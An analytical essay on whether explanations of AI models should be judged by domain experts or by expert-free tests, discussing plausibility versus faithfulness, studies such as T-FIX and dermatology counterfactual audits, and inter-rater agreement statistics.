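# Should explanations of AI models be judged by domain experts or defined without them?

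## What an explanation of an AI model is and who is asked to judge it

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a model gave a particular output, or how the model works in general. Its products include heat maps, written reasons, lists of the most important inputs and diagrams of a model's internal parts. Each of these is an explanation in the broad sense of a statement, picture or description that is meant to show why the model gave its output. Researchers disagree about who or what should determine whether an explanation is good. Some would leave this judgment to domain experts, the people skilled in the field where the model is used, such as radiologists for a model that sorts X-rays. Others argue that relying on experts' judgments makes explanations unreliable, so researchers must either give up on explaining models or define a good explanation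 by tests that don't need an expert's opinion.

### Models and three kinds of explanation

A trained model is a mathematical function. It takes an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the fields of a loan application, and returns an output, such as a probability of pneumonia or a refusal. A training program produces the function by adjusting its numerical settings, called parameters, until the outputs match the known answers in a large set of examples. A modern neural network can have millions of parameters, and an engineer who reads them one by one learns almost nothing. Training also favours any cue that predicts the right answer in the examples, including cues unrelated to the task, which researchers call shortcuts.

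An invented model, much simpler than real ones, illustrates the problem. Its two inputs are whether a chest X-ray shows an opacity in the lung (a whitish patch that can indicate pneumonia) and whether the image has a certain hospital's marker in the corner. Each input is 0 or 1, so there are only four possible combinations. The model computes 0.2 × opacity + 0.7 × hospital marker and flags pneumonia when the score is 0.5 or more.

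| Opacity | Hospital marker | Score | Flags pneumonia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |

In every row, the flag matches the marker. If the hospital treats unusually sick patients, so that its marker predicted pneumonia well in the training data, the model will look accurate there. But a patient elsewhere with a real opacity scores 0.2 and goes unflagged. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) cites earlier work that found this kind of fault in real classifiers, by Zech and colleagues on pneumonia and by DeGrave and colleagues on COVID-19.

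Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. In the invented model, the natural attribution for an X-ray with both features is 0.2 for the opacity and 0.7 for the marker. Real images have many thousands of pixels, so software draws the numbers over the picture as a heat map, called a saliency map. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) classes saliency maps as post-hoc explanations, which may be informative about a prediction without showing how the model works.

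A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives it a standard form: the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned *p′* if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. In its example, a loan applicant learns that the bank refused her because her income was £30,000 and would have lent to her at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though Wachter and colleagues allow that several different counterfactuals often help more than the single smallest, since a person can change some facts about herself and not others. In the invented model, removing the marker from an X-ray that has both features lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2 and removes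 the flag. Removing the opacity lowers it only to 0.7, so this image has no counterfactual about the opacity alone. Such statements describe only the model. Producing them requires neither a theory of what causes pneumonia or loan default nor access to the model's internals.

An account of the internal mechanism is an attempt to identify which components inside the model produce its output. For the invented model, the formula is the whole mechanism. For a real network, researchers usually find only part of the mechanism. Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for the part of a vision transformer (a neural network that cuts an image into patches and passes information among them) that responds to text stamped on X-rays. The network has 144 attention heads, units that each assign weights to the patches. In 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays, one head put on average more than twice as much weight on the top-left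 corner as on the centre of the image. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then painted over the corner text with realistic tissue texture. The head's weight on the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and hardly changed (a factor of 0.99) in the others.

But when Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the same head in a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays, only 10 of 200 predictions changed, and images with the corner problem were affected no more than the rest (4.9% against 5.2%). Switching off three suspect heads together changed 9.8% of predictions for images with the problem and 11.7% for the rest. They conclude that the network stores the corner information redundantly, in more places than they found. The results fit equally well with the classifier making little use of the corner text when it diagnoses, so even an accurate description of a component may not explain the output.

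### Who reads an explanation

An explanation that satisfies one reader can be useless to another, so Tomsett and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that researchers should ask to whom a system is interpretable. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, group readers by how well they know the domain and the technology. Domain experts, such as doctors and bankers, use a model's outputs in their own decisions and know the domain well but the technology poorly. Machine-learning engineers know the technology well but the domain poorly, and want explanations that help them find and fix faults. Patients and bank customers usually know little about either, and want to understand a decision or contest it. Auditors have a moderate knowledge of both. Job titles are only a rough guide to what people know, because people also learn about things outside their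 field. For example, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, count doctors' growing familiarity with computer-aided diagnosis as a kind of knowledge about machine learning.

Most people affected by a decision are not experts in anything relevant, and some are legally entitled to a true account of the reasons for it. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Reasons that merely sound sensible to an experienced loan officer would not meet that standard. Congress meant the notices partly to discourage discrimination, and a lender that refused credit because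 of a protected characteristic would give a sensible-sounding reason instead.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Most of the argument below depends on the distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to the people who read it, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model does.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, drew this distinction early, under other names. A "descriptive" explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows, but a "persuasive" one matches it less closely in order to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or patience. A mild and common example of the second is cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can understand it. Herman worried that if researchers score explanations by how people respond, and people respond best to what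 they already expect, then methods that confirm users' mistaken beliefs will score well, get published and be copied.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should define and test faithfulness separately from plausibility. Both the terms and the contrast are older than their paper. They cite Herman, among others, for the contrast, and trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 work by Harrington and colleagues. Herman's contrast is slightly different because her persuasive explanations are by definition not fully accurate, so no explanation can belong to both of her types. Plausibility and faithfulness are independent, so an explanation can have either one, both or neither.

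The loan counterfactual can have both properties. Any applicant will find low income a believable reason for a refusal, and the statement is faithful if the model approves the loan when someone changes only the income, to £45,000.

Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment covers two more cases. They imagine a system that explains a text classifier with a heat map over the words. The map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The content-word maps are plausible, because the words look like reasons, but unfaithful. The punctuation maps are neither plausible nor faithful. Although every map is unfaithful, a user would do better at her task with this system, because she would soon trust the classifier only when the map looked sensible.

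The remaining case is an explanation that is faithful but convinces nobody. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which one program puts a model's internal state into words and a second program reconstructs the state from those words. The two programs could end up using a code that no human understands but that lets the second program recover the state perfectly. A more ordinary example is a true statement that experts find hard to believe, such as that an X-ray model relies on the hospital's marker.

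Faithfulness comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a perfectly faithful explanation is probably unattainable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls checking faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg are firm that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and has no place in a test of faithfulness. They reason that anyone able to tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need an explanation. This seems right about a person who only looks at the explanation, but less obviously right about one who can experiment. A radiologist who crops the marker out of the image and runs the model again has learned something about faithfulness without having understood the model beforehand.

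### Measuring a good explanation and defining one

Suppose the model has flagged an X-ray that shows both an opacity and the hospital marker. Ten radiologists look at the X-ray and read two explanations of the flag. In explanation A, the reason is the opacity, and in explanation B, it is the marker. Nine radiologists accept A and one accepts B.

The model flagged this image for a reason other than an opacity. The nine are not being careless, though, since an opacity is the proper reason to suspect pneumonia and the one they would have given themselves.

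The value of the vote depends on which of two claims about experts one accepts, and people often confuse the two. The first is that experts are a good instrument for measuring explanations, which means their judgment can be wrong. If the quality of interest is faithfulness, the formula shows that this vote was badly off, and one can ask how often that happens, with which experts, and whether a better procedure would help, such as having experts write scoring criteria in advance instead of voting. The second claim is that expert acceptance is what makes an explanation good. If that is true, the radiologists cannot have made this kind of mistake, because their nine-to-one vote makes A the better explanation and the formula doesn't matter. Experiments can provide evidence against the first claim, but challenging the second requires an argument about what explanations are for.

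Published work often fails to separate treating people's judgments as evidence of an explanation's quality from treating them as what quality consists of. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular clinicians about explanations of a heart-failure warning system, and justified the method by saying that the measure of explanation quality should be "domain-specific, subjective, and qualitative". That could mean that clinicians' impressions are the best available evidence about something else, or that quality consists of those impressions. Hu Fleischhauer (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, had language models rate explanations and compared the ratings with people's, finding a rank correlation of 0.693, where 1 would mean identical ordering. This is decent evidence that the software can stand in for human raters, but it doesn't show whether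 the human ratings reflected anything about the models being explained.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used a program that teaches chess concepts to show that most explanations raise users' satisfaction, whatever their quality or correctness. This is a problem for anyone who uses satisfaction to measure the quality of an explanation, but anyone who defines a good explanation as one that satisfies its readers would have to accept that incorrect explanations can be good. Few people would say that about chess, where the errors are easy to show. The users were learning the game, though, so the result may not hold for experts.

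Disagreements remain even if a good explanation is no longer defined as one that experts accept. Shanklin and colleagues separate three things people may disagree about: what a concept means, how to make it precise for a given use, and which indicator best measures it once it is precise. The claim that experts are a good instrument is about indicators, while the claim that their acceptance makes an explanation good is about the concept. Shanklin and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement among existing faithfulness tests to the second question, how to make the concept precise, because an explanation often leaves open exactly what it asserts. Explanation A could mean that the opacity raised the score, which is true (by 0.2), or that the model would not have flagged this image without the opacity, which is false. Radiologists who accept A may have either reading in mind, and a simple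 vote does not reveal which.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation in the field largely came down to knowing a good explanation when one sees it. They proposed replacing this with three levels of evaluation, ranging from the most realistic and resource-intensive to the least.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the top level application-grounded evaluation, in which domain experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. If the model is for diagnosis, doctors diagnose, and the experimenter measures whether the explanations lead to better results, such as more errors caught. A useful baseline is how much an explanation written by a human helps with the same task. This differs from the vote among radiologists in the invented example because it measures the experts' performance and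 doesn't require their opinion of the explanation. Such a test could therefore belong to an expert-free definition of a good explanation, even though doctors take part in it. It is also hard to arrange. Haas and colleagues set out to do an application-grounded study, but nobody had yet deployed their system, so they asked the clinicians how satisfactory they found three explanations of one standard case.

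Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people on simpler tasks, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation, or saying what would have to change to get a different output. This allows larger samples at lower cost, but lay people may miss what an expert would catch. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the example of a model that recognises bullmastiffs. Raters who know little about dogs may prefer a heat map that highlights generally dog-like areas to one that highlights what distinguishes the breed.

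Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal measure as a proxy for quality, such as sparsity, which is how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that they track something worthwhile, and they want results at each level of evaluation to inform the others. On their scheme, human studies justify the formal measures. Anyone who wants to define a good explanation without experts must either rely on such studies, perhaps by testing lay people or measuring task performance, or justify the measure in some other way.

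### How often researchers test explanations on people

Researchers test explanations of AI models with people much less often than the field's claims would suggest, though the best-known figure is too low. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with keywords for explainable or interpretable AI. They narrowed these to 253 whose titles or abstracts also contained phrases such as "human feedback" or "user interview". Three people scored the 253 papers, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had run some kind of study with humans. The figure in the title comes from dividing 128 by all 18,254 papers, which gives 0.7%.

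The second search is the weak point because it covered only titles and abstracts and looked for words like "human" or "user" next to words like "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned a "user study" but used none of the listed phrases. It would also have missed one that reported ratings by twelve radiologists without calling them users. Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would raise the share only from 0.7% to 7%. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated with users. The two samples differ, and conference papers may well be better than average, but 0.7% is still best treated as a minimum. On either count, most papers appear to do without human tests.

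Studies with human participants also don't always involve experts. Many of the 128 papers tested tools meant for doctors, pilots or security analysts on college students. Some used two or three domain experts, and 13 did not report how many people took part. In many of the evaluations, participants either said little more than whether they found the method explainable or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

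Medicine, where the case for expert judges is perhaps most natural, does somewhat better. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies, of which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases for imaging studies in which clinicians assessed the explanations. They found 51, and rejected 90 others at the full-text stage because no health professional had judged the explanations.

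## The case for letting domain experts judge

The argument for expert judges has three premises. The first is that an explanation is always for someone with a purpose, so its quality depends on that person. The second is that only people who know the field can tell whether a feature named in an explanation is meaningful in that field. The third is that experts can recognise when a model relies on a shortcut that a formal score doesn't detect. Someone could accept any one of these premises without the others, and they don't all imply the same role for experts.

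### Explanations are for someone

A regression model can predict heart disease by multiplying each risk factor by a number and adding up the results. A patient who wants to know why his risk is high, and what he could change, probably can't make sense of the formula, and with 10,000 terms even a statistician would struggle. Yet researchers often call such a model explainable as it stands, because anyone can look at the formula.

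One approach is to include the audience in the definition of an explanation. An explanation has a purpose, an audience and a language, which may be a formula, a chart or ordinary words. A good one describes the model accurately, in a language its audience understands, and helps achieve its purpose. For example, a handbook for family doctors in New Zealand turned a model of cardiovascular risk into colour-coded charts showing bands of risk by age, blood pressure, smoking and other factors. The charts are less precise than the model, but a doctor and a patient can read them together. Researchers could test whether the charts are good explanations by running a trial to see whether patients do better.

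Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as a process in which people use their background knowledge in a particular context to reason about insights into a model and come to understand it. A model can therefore be opaque to one person and fairly clear to another. In their example, someone who knows only that a light switch turns on the bulb understands enough to use it. Someone who knows that the switch closes a circuit, so that a current heats the filament, can apply the same understanding to other circuits. They want researchers to evaluate explanations by how much understanding the intended audience gains.

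In *Explainable AI*, Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024) asked people who work on or with medical AI what a good explanation needs. They used a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which the organisers revise the questions after seeing the earlier answers. Of 135 people invited, 39 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Most were health professionals or AI developers, and a smaller group were theorists in fields such as psychology, philosophy and law. In the first round, the researchers asked them to rate fragments of published definitions of an explanation. Many objected that this wrongly assumed a single definition, when the right definition depends on who needs the explanation and why.

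The panel agreed more about the attributes of a good explanation. In the second round, 97% rated it important that an explanation suit its purpose, 94% that it be comprehensible, and 91% that it suit the domain. For faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches how the system maps inputs to outputs, the figure was 84%. Only 32 people answered that round, so the gap between purpose and faithfulness is four people, too few to support a ranking. Still, the panel wanted explanations to be accurate as well as suitable, and few members seem to have thought a reader's approval was enough.

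Explanations are for someone, but that person is often a patient or an engineer rather than a domain expert. Kyrimi and colleagues had no patients on their own panel, and none of the 17 regulators they invited replied. An explanation also needn't be judged by anyone's opinion, because researchers can test whether it serves its readers by watching what they do with it, as in a trial of the New Zealand charts.

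Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues give experts a much larger role in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning* (2022). They propose a version of the Turing test that an AI system passes if its explanations can't be told apart from those of human experts. Their evidence comes mostly from birdwatching. They showed 21 expert birdwatchers photographs annotated with either heat maps or the kind of labelled arrows found in field guides. On a seven-point scale, the birdwatchers gave the arrows a median of 7 for emphasising the right areas, compared with 3 for the heat maps, and 6.5 for being worth recommending, compared with 2.

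In a second experiment, 336 students learned to tell similar species apart. Those who saw labelled arrows needed fewer attempts than the others. Heat maps did no better than just telling students the right answer, even though the researchers had drawn them by hand to highlight the same features as the arrows. The experts had therefore preferred the kind of explanation that helped students learn, which is decent evidence that experts know what helps people learn their subject.

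It is less clear whether experts also know what explains a network's output. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same photographs, with different random starting values. According to the heat maps, each network relied on only one of the two markings that birdwatchers use to identify the species. Pazzani and colleagues would still report both markings to the user, because users care more about the bird than about the network. That is sensible for someone learning to identify birds, but it would be wrong as an account of why either network gave its answer. Anyone judging an explanation, expert or not, first has to know whether it is meant to teach the subject or to describe how the network reached its answer.

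### Whether a named feature means anything

Suppose a language model classifies a distant object as a Type Ia supernova, a particular kind of exploding star, because its light declines at all wavelengths. Astronomers know that this plausible-sounding reason is weak, since many short-lived events in the sky fade this way and most of them are not Type Ia supernovae.

The example comes from *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built to capture this sort of knowledge. It measures "expert alignment", which is how far the claims in an explanation match the concepts and evidence that experts consider relevant. The explanations are short texts that language models write alongside their answers to seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine.

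FIX, an earlier benchmark by Jin and colleagues, did something similar for explanations that consist of groups of input features, such as patches of an image. It scores each group against the experts' criteria. Each feature then gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does, and the final score is the average over all features. This method is hard to apply to text, because a writer can repeat a point in different words, make something up, or spread one piece of evidence over several sentences.

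Havaldar and colleagues first developed the criteria with ten experts, five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology. To save the experts' time, they used OpenAI's o3 deep research, a language model that searches the literature, to draft a list of criteria with citations for each task. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is that being over 65 makes it progress faster and raises the risk of death. The experts then removed wrong or irrelevant criteria, added missing ones and refined the list over at least two rounds. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged.

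After that, the scoring runs without experts. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, carries out the steps that need judgement:

1. It splits the explanation into single claims and merges any that repeat each other.
2. It discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. About 77% of claims survive.
3. For each criterion, it gathers all the surviving claims that bear on it.
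4. It labels each group's match with its criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).

Each claim gets the highest label of any group it belongs to, and discarded or unmatched claims get 0. The score is the average of these values across all claims.

For instance, an explanation of a high sepsis risk might make four claims: the patient has a temperature of 102°F, has a raised heart rate, is 37 years old and looks distressed. The temperature and heart rate together meet a standard criterion that requires at least two abnormal signs, so those two claims get 1 each. The claim about age gets 0 because 37 doesn't match the age criterion. If the patient's record doesn't mention distress, that claim also gets 0, and the explanation scores 2/4, or 0.5.

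Havaldar and colleagues originally scored each claim separately. They rebuilt the method and added the third step after the experts pointed out that some criteria, like the one about two abnormal signs, depend on several claims at once. This is good evidence for the premise, because the researchers used domain knowledge to correct the test itself.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with four styles of prompt and 100 examples per task. The range of average scores was wide:

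| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Classifying astronomical objects | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Rating politeness | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Identifying emotions | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Finding safe areas to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Predicting cardiac arrest | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.30 | 0.56 |

No model came first on every task, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or self-questioning didn't reliably help. Havaldar and colleagues also found no consistent relation between the score for a model's explanations and how often its answers were right. With one style of prompt, GPT-5.2-Pro gave the kinds of reasons astronomers give and scored 0.88 for its explanations of astronomical objects, but it classified only 22% of the objects correctly.

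The score also doesn't measure faithfulness, since no step checks whether the model that wrote the explanation used the features it mentions. A true statement that an X-ray model relied on the hospital's marker would get 0, because no radiologist would list the marker among the signs of pneumonia. T-FIX can, however, measure whether an explanation consists of things that count as evidence in the field.

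For that purpose, experts seem to notice things that others miss. They reviewed 10 to 20 scored examples per task and mostly agreed with GPT-5-mini's labels, but there were exceptions. GPT-5-mini gave full marks to the claim about the fading supernova, while the experts thought it deserved half. It also gave full marks to a claim that the word "we" conveyed solidarity, when in that conversation "we" referred to an institution. On sepsis, the experts complained that the explanations confused risk factors with diagnostic criteria.

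### Did the experts agree, or did the list lead them?

The 90% figure could mean that the draft was good and the experts agreed with it. Much of it was standard material with citations, and a doctor has little reason to rewrite a criterion found in any textbook. The experts were also willing to object, as the change to the scoring method shows.

It could also be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a given starting point. Approving a plausible criterion takes less effort than thinking of a missing one. Some of the experts' later comments suggest that they had not examined every criterion closely. When they looked at scored examples, those reviewing the cardiac task criticised a definition that counted a 30-year-old as "advanced age". Surgeons noticed that one landmark in their criteria, a lymph node near the gallbladder, isn't visible in every image, which makes the criterion hard to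 apply.

The Delphi study by Kyrimi and colleagues has a similar pattern. They took 21 attributes from the literature, of which 17 survived the first round, and the participants proposed only one more. But when the participants chose between actual explanations of two medical cases, they wanted explanations to be more visual, to suggest possible actions and to describe the training data, none of which was on the list.

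Both readings are probably partly right. I expect anchoring to be a bigger problem for criteria missing from the list than for false ones on it, since an expert who reads a false criterion at least has a chance to strike it out. An easy, direct test would be to have a second panel write a list from scratch and compare the two.

Neither reading gives much support to the view that *only* experts can do this work. If the experts truly agreed with the list, then a program that searched the literature had already produced most of what they would have written. If the list led them, their approval is weaker evidence than it looks. Havaldar and colleagues themselves make expert review optional in their instructions for extending T-FIX to a new field. Still, the program drew on literature that experts wrote, and it took living experts to see that the scoring method was wrong. A more defensible version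 of the premise is that domain knowledge has to enter the test somewhere, though not necessarily as an expert's opinion of each explanation.

### Recognising a shortcut

A model that relies on a shortcut can still look accurate, so someone has to find out which cues it uses and decide which are legitimate. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues) did this for five classifiers that try to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. Two of the five were consumer smartphone apps.

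DeGrave and colleagues used counterfactual images rather than heat maps to explain the classifiers. Heat maps can show which parts of an image influence a classifier's output, but they are little help here because a dermatologist's concepts, such as an irregular network of pigment, may overlap in the same place or spread across the whole image. For each classifier, the researchers trained an image generator to alter an image of a lesion just enough to change the classifier's output, producing one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. They trained separate generators for ordinary photographs and for images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, ten in all.

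Two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which image was which. For each pair, they recorded which image looked more like a melanoma and which attributes differed. DeGrave and colleagues combined these notes over thousands of images. They counted an attribute as pointing towards malignancy if the dermatologists found more of it in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one.

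Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and it usually pushed the output towards melanoma, as it would a dermatologist's judgement. The exception was the classifier ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, which it had never trained on. Three classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, another sign that dermatologists use. But the audit also found cues of more doubtful value, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

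A photographer could have spotted the colour balance, but judging the surrounding skin takes medical knowledge. Brown spots there might be irrelevant, or they might be a sign of sun damage, which is associated with a higher risk of melanoma. DeGrave and colleagues call such cues only *potentially* undesirable.

The researchers kept only pairs of altered images that fell on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, so the intervention had already established that something in the difference between the images affected the classifier's output. The dermatologists then had to name that difference and say whether it made medical sense. This is a much better use of experts than asking them whether an explanation sounds right.

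The method has weaknesses, however. The two images in a pair can differ in several ways at once, so a frequent difference doesn't prove that the attribute alone changed the output. DeGrave and colleagues also point out that a subtle change could have a large effect on a classifier without a dermatologist noticing it. And they trained the generators to produce realistic images, which may not be ideal for this purpose. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the most informative image for an audit is a close one that the classifier assigns to the other class, whether or not it's the most realistic.

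A formal test of accuracy was also enough to show that something was wrong. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on the one collection of images known not to overlap with any of their training data. The audit then identified possible causes of the failure.

*Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 study of counterfactual images of the retina, included a test with ophthalmologists and AI researchers. The ophthalmologists could hardly tell the generated images from real ones. This supports using such images with experts, but the study examined realism and clinical content and did not search for shortcuts.

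Other researchers have tried to automate parts of the search. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a program for models that identify medical concepts in an image and then make a diagnosis from them. The program switches concepts on or off and looks for the smallest change that alters the diagnosis. This can show that a diagnosis depends on a certain concept, but whether the concept is proper evidence for the disease is still a medical question.

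*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model to judge the internal features of an image classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The language model looks at the five X-rays that most strongly activate a feature and scores the feature from 0 (real evidence of the disease) to 10 (clearly spurious). Its instructions list examples of spurious cues, including chest drains. A drain is an excellent predictor of a collapsed lung because doctors insert one to treat it, but for the same reason it's useless for finding undiagnosed patients. Whoever wrote the instructions had to know this, so the method relies on a good deal of medical knowledge even though no physician judges the individual features.

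### Small panels

One objection to all this work is that the panels are tiny. Two dermatologists annotated the skin images, and ten experts covered seven tasks for T-FIX. Havaldar and colleagues concede that more experts would have made their criteria more robust, but say they were limited by who was available. Their partial reply is that the criteria are modular. Their experts reached a consensus, but the method doesn't require one, and a user who disagrees with a criterion can replace it and rerun the scoring.

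Swapping lists works well for a hospital that knows whose priorities it wants to apply. It is less helpful for judging whether an explanation is good, because the same text may score 0.5 with one list and 0.8 with another, and T-FIX provides no way to choose between the lists. Swapping also doesn't correct a mistake that all the available experts share.

The dermatology audit uses the classifier's own output to determine whether a change mattered to the classifier, so that finding depends less on the size of the panel. A third dermatologist might have noticed a difference that the other two overlooked, or disagreed with them about what it was, but her opinion could not have altered the change's effect on the classifier.

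## The argument that expert-only judgement makes explanations unreliable

The dermatologists who audited the skin-cancer classifiers didn't have to decide whether an explanation was true. Experts often do have to, when researchers show them an explanation, ask whether it is good and treat the answer as final. The argument against this practice has four premises:

1. If expert acceptance is the only test of an explanation, an explanation that passes is no more reliable than that acceptance.
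2. Experts disagree with each other about explanations.
3. What experts accept depends more on what they already believe about the subject than on what the model does.
4. Experts can't recognise evidence that their field doesn't know about.

If all four are true, nobody should rely on an explanation just because experts accept it.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because if expert judgement is the only test, no other test can reveal its mistakes. The only way to reject the premise is to hold that experts' acceptance is what makes an explanation good, and even then disagreement among experts would be a problem. The other premises are claims about how experts behave, so they need evidence.

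### Do experts agree?

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement. Two radiologists who accept every explanation they see will agree 100% of the time, even if neither of them reads a word. Researchers therefore use agreement coefficients, which compare the disagreement they observe with the disagreement they would expect by chance. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha, which *MedTutor* (2026), a paper on software for medical education, gives as

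α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two radiologists each accept or reject ten explanations and give the same verdict on eight of them. How much this 80% agreement is worth depends on how often they say yes:

| Both accept | Both reject | They differ | Observed disagreement | Expected by chance | α |
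|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In the top row, each radiologist accepts nine of the ten explanations. Two people who accepted 90% of explanations at random would differ 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), so these two agree slightly less often than they would by chance. In the bottom row, each accepts five, and random verdicts would differ half the time. Krippendorff's full version adjusts for small samples and gives −0.06 for the top row and 0.62 for the bottom. For scores on a scale, researchers usually square the gap between two scores, so the gap between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as the gap between 3 and 4.

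Researchers have not agreed on how high α should be. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), which tested explanations of bird classifiers, treats values above 0.8 as highly reliable and values below 0.67 as low, but *MedTutor* calls 0.661 good.

Agreement was poor by either standard in a recent engineering study. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) presents a program that explains the decisions of model predictive control, a method that repeatedly forecasts how a system will behave and chooses the actions that best meet a set objective while keeping the system within limits. An explanation might be that a greenhouse controller turned on the heating early because the temperature would otherwise have dropped to 17.5°C by 10:30. Four control engineers, two psychologists and a mathematician scored such explanations from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.43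 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. On the greenhouse scenarios that the experts had in common, α was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy.

The accuracy result is the most worrying, because accuracy is the quality here that someone could check without asking for opinions. Anyone with the controller can remove a constraint, solve the problem again and see whether the action changes, as Naagarajan and colleagues do themselves. Two careful experts could still differ about the greenhouse example. The explanation calls 18°C the minimum safe temperature, but the paper sets the greenhouse's safety limit at 14°C and the bottom of its comfort range at 18°C. One engineer might mark the explanation down for this, while another might credit it for getting the forecast right.

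Naagarajan and colleagues say low agreement is to be expected, and cite an α of −0.08 to 0.31 among expert groups who evaluated explanations of medical AI. They attribute this range to a survey by Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2018), *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, which came out as a preprint and later in a journal. But the preprint doesn't contain the range or any other agreement coefficient. It reviews design goals and evaluation methods, and its one case study is about fake news. The range may come from another paper, but until someone finds that paper, the range isn't evidence about medical experts.

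*Visual explanations for polyp detection* (Hicks, Storås and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. In the study, 54 medical professionals from eight countries viewed ten images of the bowel, each with a model's prediction of whether it contained a polyp (a growth that can become cancerous). For each image, they chose the more helpful of two heat maps, made with the popular methods Grad-CAM and SHAP. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a coefficient like α for larger groups) of 0.049.

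One objection is that raters can agree more than a low coefficient suggests. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), α was about 0.01, but 76–78% of ratings were within one point of each other. The paper attributes the low α to experts being consistently stricter than other raters. A difference in strictness does lower α, even when two people rank the explanations in the same order. But agreement within one point can easily happen by chance. Two people picking at random from three neighbouring scores would be that close seven times out of nine, or 78% of the time. Calculating agreement among the experts alone would be a better test of whether their strictness explains the low α.

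Naagarajan and colleagues object that their experts agreed more when they compared methods. Depending on the question, the experts chose the researchers' program over LIME or SHAP, two standard feature-attribution methods, 62% to 71% of the time. This is a real preference, but the agreement is weaker than it sounds. If 68% of votes go one way, two votes drawn at random will match only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

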